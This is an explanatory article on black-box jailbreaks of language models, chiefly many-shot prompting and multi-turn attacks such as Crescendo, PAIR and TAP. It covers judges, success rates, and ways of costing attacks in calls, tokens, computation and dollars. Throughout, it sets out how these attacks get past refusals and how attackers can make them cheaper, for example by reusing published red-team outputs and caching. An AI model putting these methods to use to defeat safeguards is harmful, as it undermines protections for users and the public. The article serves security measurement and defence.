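# What black-box jailbreak attacks cost: written demonstrations, attacker models, and what cheaper attacks give up

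## What are many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or other safeguards should prevent, such as writing instructions for a weapon. A many-shot jailbreak is a single very long prompt containing dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over a conversation, which is usually conducted by a second language model instead of a person. Both work through the kind of access that developers sell to ordinary customers, but they use different resources, so it is hard to say which requires less.

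### Safety training and black-box access

A language model learns to write by predicting text from an enormous collection, and it also learns things its developer doesn't want it to pass on. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedies. Developers train the model further on human feedback so that it learns to refuse certain requests, place standing instructions (a system prompt) before the conversation, and add guardrails, which are separate filters that block undesired outputs. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers layering such safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. An attack that gets past the model's refusal may therefore still be blocked by a filter.

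Safety training leaves much of a model's ability in place. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means the attacker is the system's own user, not an outsider who plants instructions in a web page for the model to read.

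Many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks are both black-box attacks, meaning the attacker sees only what goes into the target model (the model under attack) and what comes out. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, internal states, word probabilities, safety classifiers or system prompt. The attacker can still send text, read the reply and try again, for as long as the provider's usage limits and abuse checks allow. A white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the output and optimise the prompt accordingly. Black-box attackers can't do this, so they have to find prompts by imitation, persuasion or trial and error.

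### The many-shot attack

The many-shot attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains several English sentences with French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, the model will normally translate it into French. Researchers call each example a shot, or demonstration. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how many demonstrations fit. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows were typically about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and had reached a million or more for some models by April 2024.

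In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used that extra room for demonstrations of misbehaviour. They generated hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled these pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and added the real request at the end. The target received the whole dialogue as one query and had written none of it.

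Anthropic reports that the target will still likely refuse when the prompt contains only a handful of invented exchanges. The attack works more often as the number of exchanges grows, following a regular curve known as a power law. Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, and took this as some evidence that ordinary in-context learning drives the attack. Similar curves do not establish a shared mechanism, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, suppressing the attack inside the model could also weaken an ability that customers rely on.

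### The multi-turn attack

An automated multi-turn attack is a loop with three parts. An attacker model writes a message, the target model replies, and a judge, which is another model or a classifier, scores the reply against the harmful goal. A control rule then decides whether to carry on, rephrase, go back to an earlier point or stop. Zhang and colleagues write the target's reply at turn $t$ as

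$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the attacker's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides have written before it. The history is what the attack exploits. Each message can look harmless by itself while the accumulated conversation moves the target towards an answer it would have refused at the outset. Some attacks plan all their messages beforehand, and others write each one in response to the last reply.

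Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known multi-turn jailbreak. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal and escalates in small steps, each building on the target's previous reply. If the target refuses, they remove the refused message from the conversation and try another wording.

The same researchers ran a small experiment on why this works, using the open model Llama 2 70B and a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. After two preparatory questions, the model almost always began to comply if the final request only referred back to its own text, but almost never if the request named the word. The experiment covers one model and one short conversation, but it suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the target's own words. Crescendo is still used as a test. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of the geometry of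 adversarial conversations, runs it with a limit of eight turns and two backtracks.

### An attacker model does not require a conversation

Two methods from 2023 use an attacker model to improve a single prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score and writes a new prompt. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 of these streams in parallel for up to three rounds each, which allowed at most 90 target calls (responses from the target) per request.

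TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, turns that chain into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them, and the best of the rest become the starting points for the next round. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly a single chain in this tree. When they removed the pruning, the attack needed nearly twice as many calls to the target.

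PAIR is a single-turn attack, even though its attacker model works in a chat format and keeps a full record of past attempts. The target receives each new prompt with no history.

Using an attacker model and using several turns are therefore separate choices, and attacks exist in every combination:

| | The target sees one prompt at a time | The target sees a growing conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker model | Many-shot jailbreak | Crescendo run by hand |
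| Attacker model | PAIR, TAP | Automated Crescendo |

Russinovich and colleagues first tested Crescendo by typing conversations into public chat services by hand, with at most four attempts per task. They later built a tool that used GPT-4 as both the attacker model and the judge. This difference matters when comparing the resources that attacks need, because if automated Crescendo beats a many-shot prompt, the reason could be the conversation, the attacker model or the larger number of tries.

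### Judges and the attack success rate

During an attack, a judge's score determines the next move, so an error wastes effort or ends the search too early. A judge's verdict after the attack determines whether the attempt counts as a success, so an error at that stage changes the published result.

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but it also classed 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, misclassified only 7% of the failed attacks, though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successful jailbreaks. That choice is defensible, but it means their results aren't directly comparable with those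 of a study that used GPT-4 as the judge.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack succeeds. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, build the number of permitted tries into the definition:

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1 \le b \le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b})$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $x_i$ is one request, $y_{i,b}$ is the target's response on call number $b$, and $G$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A request counts as broken if the judge marks any of the first $B$ responses as a success. Extra tries can therefore raise the ASR but never lower it, so an ASR is hard to interpret without its budget (the most the attacker may spend).

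Other papers use the same name for something else. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated attack ten times on each task and reported both the share of runs that succeeded and the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. The second figure is never smaller than the first and is often much larger.

### What each family consumes

Every black-box attack has to call the target, as He and colleagues point out, but the other ingredients vary. The main ones are these:

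| Resource | Many-shot jailbreak | Multi-turn jailbreak with an attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Dozens to hundreds, reusable across requests | At most a few sample attacks, in the attacker model's instructions |
| Context length | Often tens of thousands of tokens at once | Starts short and grows with each turn |
| Target calls | One per attempt | One per turn, plus retries and restarts |
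| Attacker calls | None during the attack | Usually one or more per turn; fewer with a plan made in advance |
| Judge calls | One per response, to score it | Often several per turn, to steer and to score |
| Human skill | Assembling suitable demonstrations | Designing the loop and the attacker model's instructions |

These resources have no natural common unit, and an attack that uses little of one often uses a lot of another. A many-shot attempt, for example, takes a single call to the target model, but the prompt can be very long. When Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt the attack for comparison, 128 demonstrations and the task came to 33,000 tokens. The standard GPT-4 of the time accepted only 8,000, so they had to switch to a version with a larger context window and cut the demonstrations to 100.

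Their own attack, by contrast, used short prompts, but its settings allowed ten rounds per run and ten runs per task, so one request could take up to about a hundred calls to the target model. A separate judge checked replies for refusals, and two more judges assessed whether an answer met the goal.

An attacker can write demonstrations in advance and reuse them for many requests. An adaptive conversation has to start again for each new request, because its later messages depend on the target's replies. Which method takes less work may therefore depend on how many requests the attacker has.

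Human skill is the hardest cost to estimate. *M2S* (2025), a paper on compressing multi-turn attacks into single prompts, treats expert labour as the main expense of manual multi-turn attacks. An attacker model replaces most of that labour, but someone still has to write its instructions, and a safety-trained model may refuse to act as the attacker.

### The access each family needs

The basic many-shot attack also requires an interface that accepts an invented dialogue history, including replies the target model never gave. Anil and colleagues noted that the consumer applications ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not support this, so the attack needed an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

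That kind of access is still available. According to Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, the caller by default sends the full conversation with every request, and earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. Developers use this design to supply examples and manage long conversations. Anthropic also offers a test feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) recommends keeping the history on the server, or signing it cryptographically, so that a caller cannot alter it unnoticed. Under the default design, an attacker can submit an invented history, though it may not work on a current model.

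Multi-turn attacks need less from the interface. Crescendo works through normal conversation, and its inventors first ran it in ordinary chat windows. When a message was refused, they edited it, or started over if the service did not allow editing. But the attack depends on the target remembering the conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for testing language models, notes that systems with no memory of earlier turns, or with a short context window, are more resistant to it.

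An attacker can make fewer calls to the target by writing demonstrations, or reduce human labour by paying for an attacker model. *M2S* describes the usual trade-off as one in which single prompts are cheap and fast, but each is less likely to get through strong safeguards. People who measure and defend these systems therefore need to know whether a cheaper attack achieves the same results. The saving means little if the attack works only on easier requests or weaker targets, or if its answers satisfy a judge but are of no use to anyone.

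## How is the cost of an attack counted?

Researchers count the cost of a jailbreak mainly in target calls, tokens, floating-point operations or dollars. Whether a many-shot jailbreak or a conversation looks cheaper can depend on which unit they use.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses the target generates | Prompt length, attacker and judge calls, preparation |
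| Tokens | Text the models read and write | The size of each model, and the higher price of writing |
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic the models perform | How often the target's provider sees the attacker |
| Dollars | Charges for using the models | Labour, equipment, the risk of losing an account |

### The four units

Target calls are the easiest unit to observe, because anyone who sends requests to a model can count the responses, but the count still needs rules about what to include. He and colleagues include every response the target generates, even refusals, blocked answers and responses to exploratory queries made before the attack itself. If one request returns ten sampled answers, they count ten calls. The length of the prompt does not affect the count.

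Token counts pick up that difference. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), which hides a harmful request in a long stretch of harmless text, sets the attacker a budget of $B$ tokens. With a request of about 100 tokens and $L$ tokens of harmless text, the attacker can afford

$$\frac{B}{100 + L}$$

attempts. The best length of harmless text was 1,000 tokens on a budget of 10,000, and 10,000 tokens on a budget of 50,000. The smaller budget therefore paid for about nine attempts and the larger one for about five. Measured in target calls, the attacker with five times as many tokens would seem to have spent less.

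A token does not represent a fixed amount of work, however, because a large model performs more arithmetic on each one than a small model does. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual additions and multiplications involved. A standard approximation for one forward pass, in which a model processes a piece of text, is

$$C \approx 2NL$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and $L$ is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion performs about 140 billion. The approximation omits some of the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the context, so the formula understates the cost of very long prompts.

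Customers of commercial models pay in dollars. Providers usually charge much less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes, so *Efficient Agents* (2025) calculates the two costs separately. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) gives OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1-mini as \$0.40 per million input tokens and \$1.60 per million output tokens.

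Dollar totals tend to cover only the cost of using the models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on security tasks, also counts the price of paid search tools but excludes servers, storage and analysts' time. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their tools, and they present their dollar estimates as a way to compare systems, not as absolute prices.

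### A worked example in tokens

Anil and colleagues found that their attack worked consistently with 256 demonstrations, and their prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. A 256-shot prompt uses about that many tokens in a single call if each demonstration takes around 270, which is close to the rate in the prompts that Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt.

Suppose that in a multi-turn attack each of the attacker's messages has 100 tokens and each reply has 400. The target has to receive the earlier conversation again at every turn, so it reads 100 tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second, 1,100 at the third, and so on. Over $n$ turns, the total input is

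$$100n + 500 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A ten-turn conversation uses 23,500 input tokens, and a 17-turn conversation uses 69,700, about as many as the 256-shot prompt. Three ten-turn conversations also use about 70,000. A single short conversation therefore uses fewer tokens than the 256-shot prompt, but an attacker who needs a few restarts loses that advantage.

These totals count only the target's input tokens. If the attacker model also rereads the conversation before writing each message, that adds another 22,500 input tokens over ten turns, not counting its own instructions. A judge that scores each reply adds more tokens.

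Papers may not all count tokens this way. *M2S* joins all the messages and replies up to the final request and counts them once. For the ten-turn conversation above, that gives 4,600 tokens instead of 23,500. The smaller figure is right for checking whether a conversation fits in the context window, but it underestimates the bill unless the provider charges nothing for repeated text.

### What prompt caching changes

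Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they keep a processed copy of the start of a prompt and charge less for that text when a later request begins with exactly the same text. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on business tasks, lists prices for 18 models, with separate rates for writing to the cache and reading from it where such rates exist. For GPT-4.1-mini, *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing* gives a cached rate of \$0.10 per million input tokens, a quarter of the normal price.

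The table below applies the GPT-4.1-mini prices to the worked example, on the assumptions that all repeated text qualifies for the discount, storing it costs nothing extra, and each of the target's replies is 400 tokens long. In a conversation, a reply counts as new input the first time the attacker sends it back.

| Attack | Input tokens | Output tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
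| 256-shot prompt, first request | 70,000 | 400 | 2.9 cents | 2.9 cents |
| 256-shot prompt, later requests | 70,000 | 400 | 2.9 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 10-turn conversation | 23,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 cents | 1.0 cents |
| 17-turn conversation | 69,700 | 6,800 | 3.9 cents | 2.0 cents |

Without caching, the ten-turn conversation costs a little over half as much as the many-shot prompt. With caching, the many-shot prompt is cheaper from the second request onwards, because nearly all of it stays the same. To get the full discount, the attacker must send the next request before the stored copy expires and keep the demonstrations in the same order, since reshuffling them for each attempt would lose most of the discount.

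The discount saves less on a conversation because the later messages are new each time and more of the cost is for output, which isn't discounted. These figures also leave out the attacker model and the judge, so they understate the cost of an automated conversation.

Token counts also depend on whether cached reads are included. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of AI agents' written instructions, excludes them from the token totals it displays. Under that convention, a 70,000-token prompt would add almost nothing to the count after its first use.

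### One measure or several?

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for measuring every attack on a single scale of computation. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the computational effort needed to break a system. In their example, one model agrees to write a defamatory article on the first attempt and another agrees on the tenth. Both have an ASR of 100% in a test that allows ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort to break.

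For a black-box attack with an attacker model, they calculate the computation at each step as

$$c = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A$$

The three terms are the computation used by the target, the judge and the attacker model. Each is the model's parameter count multiplied by a number of tokens, which is the length of the reply for the target, the length of the input for the judge, and the combined length of input and output for the attacker model. The researchers add up this computation until the attack succeeds or its budget runs out. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation used, and read off how much is needed to succeed on half of them.

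This scale is attractive because it doesn't depend on the hardware and works for very different attacks. For instance, it assigns more computation to a white-box attack that tests 128 candidate prompts in one step than to an attack that tests one. Ehghaghi and colleagues also argue that computation can be converted into energy, time or money with the right factor.

Two months later, He and colleagues objected that only the companies know how much computation closed models use, so outsiders have to estimate it. They also argued that target calls and attacker computation aren't interchangeable, because every target call exposes the attacker to rate limits, abuse detection and possible account suspension, while running an attacker model on the attacker's own computer doesn't, however much computation it uses. One of the attacks they tested could rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending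 it to the target once, which saves target calls by using more attacker calls. They therefore set the budget in target calls and reported attacker calls separately.

For commercial systems, He and colleagues have the better argument. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested open models with at most 8 billion parameters and left closed frontier models to future work. Their conversion to money is also less simple than it sounds, because providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and writes, while the formula treats them alike. In the example above, the target model handles about 9% more tokens in the 17-turn conversation than in the many-shot attack, but without caching the conversation costs about 35% more.

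The formula undercounts the computation in many-shot attacks. Its target term includes the reply, typically 180 to 320 tokens in the experiments, but not the prompt. This makes little difference when the prompt is short, but it would leave out almost all the computation in an attack with a 70,000-token prompt. The judge read around 2,000 tokens per step, so by this formula a judge as large as the target does several times as much computation as the target. A human attacker could avoid the judge's computation by reading the answers instead.

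The number of target calls is also an incomplete measure. He and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out token use, prices and the labour of writing templates, and that their protocol doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks. A study comparing many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks would do better to report target calls, attacker calls and judge calls separately, along with each model's input and output tokens. Readers could then work out the cost in dollars, and also the computation if they knew the models' sizes.

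### Cost per success

Attackers pay for their failures as well as their successes. The usual way to account for this is to divide the average spending per attempt by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average spending per attempt}}{\text{ASR}}$$

If an attempt costs \$0.30 and half of all attempts succeed, each success costs \$0.60 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which applies the same ratio to ordinary problem-solving, explains that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $s$, the first success takes $1/s$ attempts on average. If no attempt succeeds, the cost is infinite.

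When some attempts fail, a success costs more than an attempt. *The Trojan Example* (2025) adds up five rounds of its attack to get \$0.0185 per attempt, and describes this as less than two cents per jailbreak. At a success rate of 80%, the cost per success would be 2.3 cents. But the calculation also overstates the cost of some attempts, since an attack that succeeds in the first round doesn't need the other four.

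Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use cost per success to measure how much a defence slows down multi-turn attacks. They count cost in turns for Crescendo, in whole attempts for some other attacks, and in search iterations for attacks without a fixed sequence of turns. Because the units differ, raw costs can't be compared between attacks, so they divide each attack's cost against the defended model by its cost against the undefended one, which cancels the unit.

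Cost per success becomes unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report that their defence multiplied one attack's cost per success by 122. That figure is based on two successes in 120 requests, an ASR of 1.7%. A third success would have cut the multiplier to about 80.

An average can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose an attack always works on half the requests in a test set and never works on the rest. Its ASR is 50%, so the calculated cost per success is twice the cost of an attempt. But an attacker would pay for only one attempt on a request where the attack works, and would never get an answer to the others, however much they spent. The assumption of independent attempts fails here because repeating the attack on the same request gives the same result.

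Cost rankings also depend on how success is defined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at \$0.127, but ranked third when the researchers counted tasks completed in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. Likewise, a jailbreaker who needs one answer might prefer a different attack from one who needs a dependable method.

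### Fixed costs and the break-even point

The costs described so far recur with each attempt. Many-shot attacks also have a fixed cost, because someone has to write or generate the demonstrations before the first attempt. Papers often leave out such costs. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, for example, excludes the cost of generating its harmless text, on the grounds that an attacker does this once and can use a small model.

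Let $F$ be the fixed cost, $M$ the number of attempts that share it, $v$ the cost of each attempt and $s$ the success rate. The attacker spends $F + Mv$ in total and can expect $sM$ successes. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F/M + v}{s}$$

A rival method with no fixed cost, a cost per attempt of $v_0$ and a success rate of $s_0$ costs $v_0/s_0$ per success. Setting the two equal and solving for $M$ gives the break-even point:

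$$M^* = \frac{F}{\dfrac{s\,v_0}{s_0} - v}$$

The following figures are invented. Suppose a set of demonstrations costs \$50 to prepare, each attempt then costs \$0.21, and 60% of attempts succeed. The rival costs \$0.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so it costs \$0.60 per success. The break-even point is

$$M^* = \frac{50}{0.6 \times 0.30 / 0.5 - 0.21} = \frac{50}{0.15} \approx 333$$

At 100 attempts, the prepared attack costs \$1.18 per success, almost double the rival's price. At 1,000 attempts, it costs \$0.43.

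The break-even point depends heavily on the success rate. If the prepared attack succeeds 40% of the time instead of 60%, it needs about 1,667 attempts to break even. At 35% or below it never does, because each success costs at least \$0.60 even before counting the demonstrations. A provider may also update the target or its filters and make the preparation worthless before the attacker has recovered its cost.

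Setting up a multi-turn attack is also a fixed cost, although programming a published method has become quick. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns research papers on jailbreaks into working code. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, with no manual programming. The reproduced success rates averaged within a percentage point of the published ones, although individual attacks were off by as much as 20 points. The 28.2 minutes doesn't include the work of inventing the attack.

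### Building the cost into the success rate

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a cost-aware ASR that takes points off for repeated target calls. For each request $i$, the score is

$$Z_i = \max\left(0,\; S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of target calls after the first, and $N$ is the most additional calls allowed. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose 0.2, so a success scores between 0.8 and 1. The cost-aware ASR is the average score over all requests, and they recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary ASR.

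The penalty is meant to reflect that each additional call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The paper doesn't test how well any detection system does this, and the formula relies on some strong assumptions about detection. Because the penalty grows with the square of the number of calls, the first few extra calls add almost nothing to it and the last few add the most. That could suit a monitor that gradually accumulates evidence across calls. If each call instead carried the same independent chance of detection, the first extra call would reduce the attacker's chance of going unnoticed more than any later one.

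The penalty also depends on the limit $N$. Ten extra calls lose 5% of a success when the limit is 20, but 0.03% when it is 250. Menon and Cheng gave PAIR 20 iterations and a white-box attack 250, so the same number of calls carries a different penalty for each attack.

A further difficulty is that their scores for PAIR don't show whether it succeeded early or late. On all three target models, the cost-aware score is exactly 80% of the ordinary ASR; on one of them, it falls from 60% to 48%. The formula gives this result if every successful run is counted as using its full budget, and the researchers report that PAIR used all 20 iterations.

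Failed attacks score zero however many calls they used, and calls to the attacker model don't count. A many-shot jailbreak that works on its only call would keep its full score, even with a 70,000-token prompt.

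## How many demonstrations does a many-shot attack need, and who writes them?

The number depends on the target and on what the attacker wants. In the original 2024 experiments, about eight demonstrations made Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time. Overtly harmful requests needed roughly a hundred or more demonstrations to succeed that often, and one category never reached that rate. An unrestricted, helpful-only model wrote the demonstrations beforehand, but the attack uses no attacker model while it runs.

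### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues attacked five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. The tests covered malicious requests in four categories, yes/no questions that measure traits such as psychopathy, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model answers with an insult.

For the malicious requests, a classifier built on Claude 2.0 detected whether the target had refused, but did not check whether an answer was correct or useful. The classifier was about 98% accurate on 2,000 examples that people had labelled. The table gives the share of requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

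| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The researchers report no effect with 5 demonstrations. They say the attack works "consistently" with 256, which is generous for the malicious requests, since between 27% and 61% of them still failed at 205. They saw no plateau even at nearly 70,000 tokens, so the experiments don't show where success would level off. In the discriminatory category, though, the last 77 demonstrations added only three percentage points.

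The other tests were easier for the attacker. On the personality questions, around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour nearly 100% of the time. Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. Safety training may make models more resistant to giving dangerous instructions than to being rude, but the experiments did not test this. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the behaviour and the target success rate.

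### The longest prompt is not always the cheapest

The same results give a rough cost per success. If all demonstrations are about the same length, the attacker's input bill is proportional to the number sent. With 64 demonstrations per request, 36.7% of the deceptive requests succeeded, so the attacker sent about 174 demonstrations for each success. With 205 per request, the attacker sent about 282 for each success.

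The other categories follow the same pattern. The prompt length that required sending the fewest demonstrations per success was 64 for discriminatory requests (193 sent per success) and illegal goods (205), and 128 for violent or hateful requests (443). The 205-shot prompt needed the fewest target calls per success in every category because it failed least often. An attacker worried about detection would therefore choose a longer prompt than one worried about cost.

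These figures are averages, so someone who wants the answer to one particular question may still need the longest prompt that fits.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues described the effect of adding demonstrations with the formula

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

$P$ is the probability that the target assigns to a particular harmful response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many requests. The minus sign makes the left side positive, and a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets the height of the curve, so a larger $C$ means the attack is less effective at the start. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. $K$ is a floor that the curve can't go below, however many demonstrations are added.

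Suppose that $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Halving the left side then takes four times as many demonstrations, because $4^{-0.5} = 1/2$. With an invented value of $C = 8$, the curve runs as follows:

| Demonstrations | Left side of the formula | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each step requires four times as many tokens as the one before. At about 270 tokens per demonstration, the last step adds more than 50,000 tokens.

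In this example, $P$ is the probability of one exact response, not the attack success rate, because a target can comply with a request in many different wordings. The two measures are close for a yes/no question, where the harmful response is a single word, but they differ greatly for longer answers. On the malicious requests, the left side of the formula was in the hundreds, so the probability of any one response was practically zero, yet many of the attacks succeeded. Researchers still use this measure because it changes visibly even when the attack almost never works, which lets them track progress on prompts that are too short to succeed.

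Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, again found a power law, this time on Llama 3.1 8B with demonstrations from several datasets. Four demonstrations were generally ineffective, while 48, about the most that fit in the context window they used, left the model highly susceptible. The replication is not fully independent, because Panickssery also worked on the original paper.

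Measurements inside models also point to a gradual build-up. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how two small open models represented a fixed harmful request as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16. The representation moved gradually from the region where harmful prompts normally lie to the region of harmless ones. They interpret this shift as temporarily equivalent to training the model on the demonstrations. Their derivation depends on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so the shift is better established than the explanation.

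### Other curves fit as well

Other formulas describe the data about as well as a power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a power law with three alternatives on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included ordinary reasoning questions and many-shot jailbreaks. All four formulas had similar average errors, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

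Their own formula treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the simplest case, the model has two possible behaviours, harmful and harmless. After $n$ demonstrations, the odds in favour of the harmful one are

$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{kn}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the starting probabilities of the harmful and harmless behaviours, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of a demonstration under each, and $k$ measures how much the model learns from one demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor.

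Under the Bayesian formula, safety training adds a fixed number of demonstrations to what the attacker needs. If each demonstration multiplies the odds by 1.1 and training cuts the starting odds to a tenth, the attacker needs about 24 more, whether the attack used to take 10 or 200. Under the power law, training multiplies the number needed. With $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, training that doubles $C$ quadruples it, from 10 to 40 or from 200 to 800. Both formulas fit the measured range about equally well, so a forecast far beyond that range depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

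Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still raised it again. Anil and colleagues found a similar result for Claude 2.0, where training made harmful responses less likely at the start but did not slow the rate at which added demonstrations made them more likely.

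### Larger models learned faster

Anil and colleagues also fitted the power law to models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models had larger exponents on the insult test, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given level. The number of demonstrations needed depends strongly on $\alpha$. With $K = 0$, halving the left side of the power law multiplies that number by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 16 when $\alpha$ is 0.25, 4 when it is 0.5 and 2 when it is 1.

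The researchers attributed this to larger models often being better at in-context learning of any kind. They took it as a warning that more capable models could be easier to attack unless developers found a remedy.

On some tasks, larger models did not learn faster from demonstrations. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every size accurately fit the results on factual questions and school mathematics, and only the floor changed with size. The same formula failed on the psychopathy questions. The evidence therefore supports a tendency for larger models to learn harmful behaviour faster from demonstrations, but only within one developer's models and on some tasks. It doesn't support using size to rank the vulnerability of models from different companies.

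### Who writes the demonstrations?

Anil and colleagues used a helpful-only model that Anthropic had not released. The model generated about 10,000 questions for the malicious category, and the researchers checked 200 questions from each of the four categories by hand. They note that people could instead write the demonstrations themselves or use an open-source helpful-only model.

Generating 256 demonstrations of 270 tokens each would cost about 11 cents at GPT-4.1-mini's price for output tokens, and generating 10,000 would cost about \$4. A helpful-only model might cost more or less, but the main burdens are likely to be getting access to such a model and the time needed to check its output.

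An attacker may not need to generate any demonstrations, because other researchers' published red-teaming data can supply them. A separate group within the research team repeated the attack with HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. HarmBench's creators had released the results of attacks on 18 models, and the group found compliant answers there to all 200 of the requests they used. With 128 demonstrations taken from this material, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests against Claude 2.0. The best black-box result HarmBench had reported for that model was 2%, from PAIR. The two attacks did not have equal budgets, so the gap is weak evidence about their relative efficiency.

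### The knowledge limit

Someone writing a demonstration of a harmful answer has to know the answer or have a model that can produce it. Anil and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon but lacks the information needed to write accurate demonstrations.

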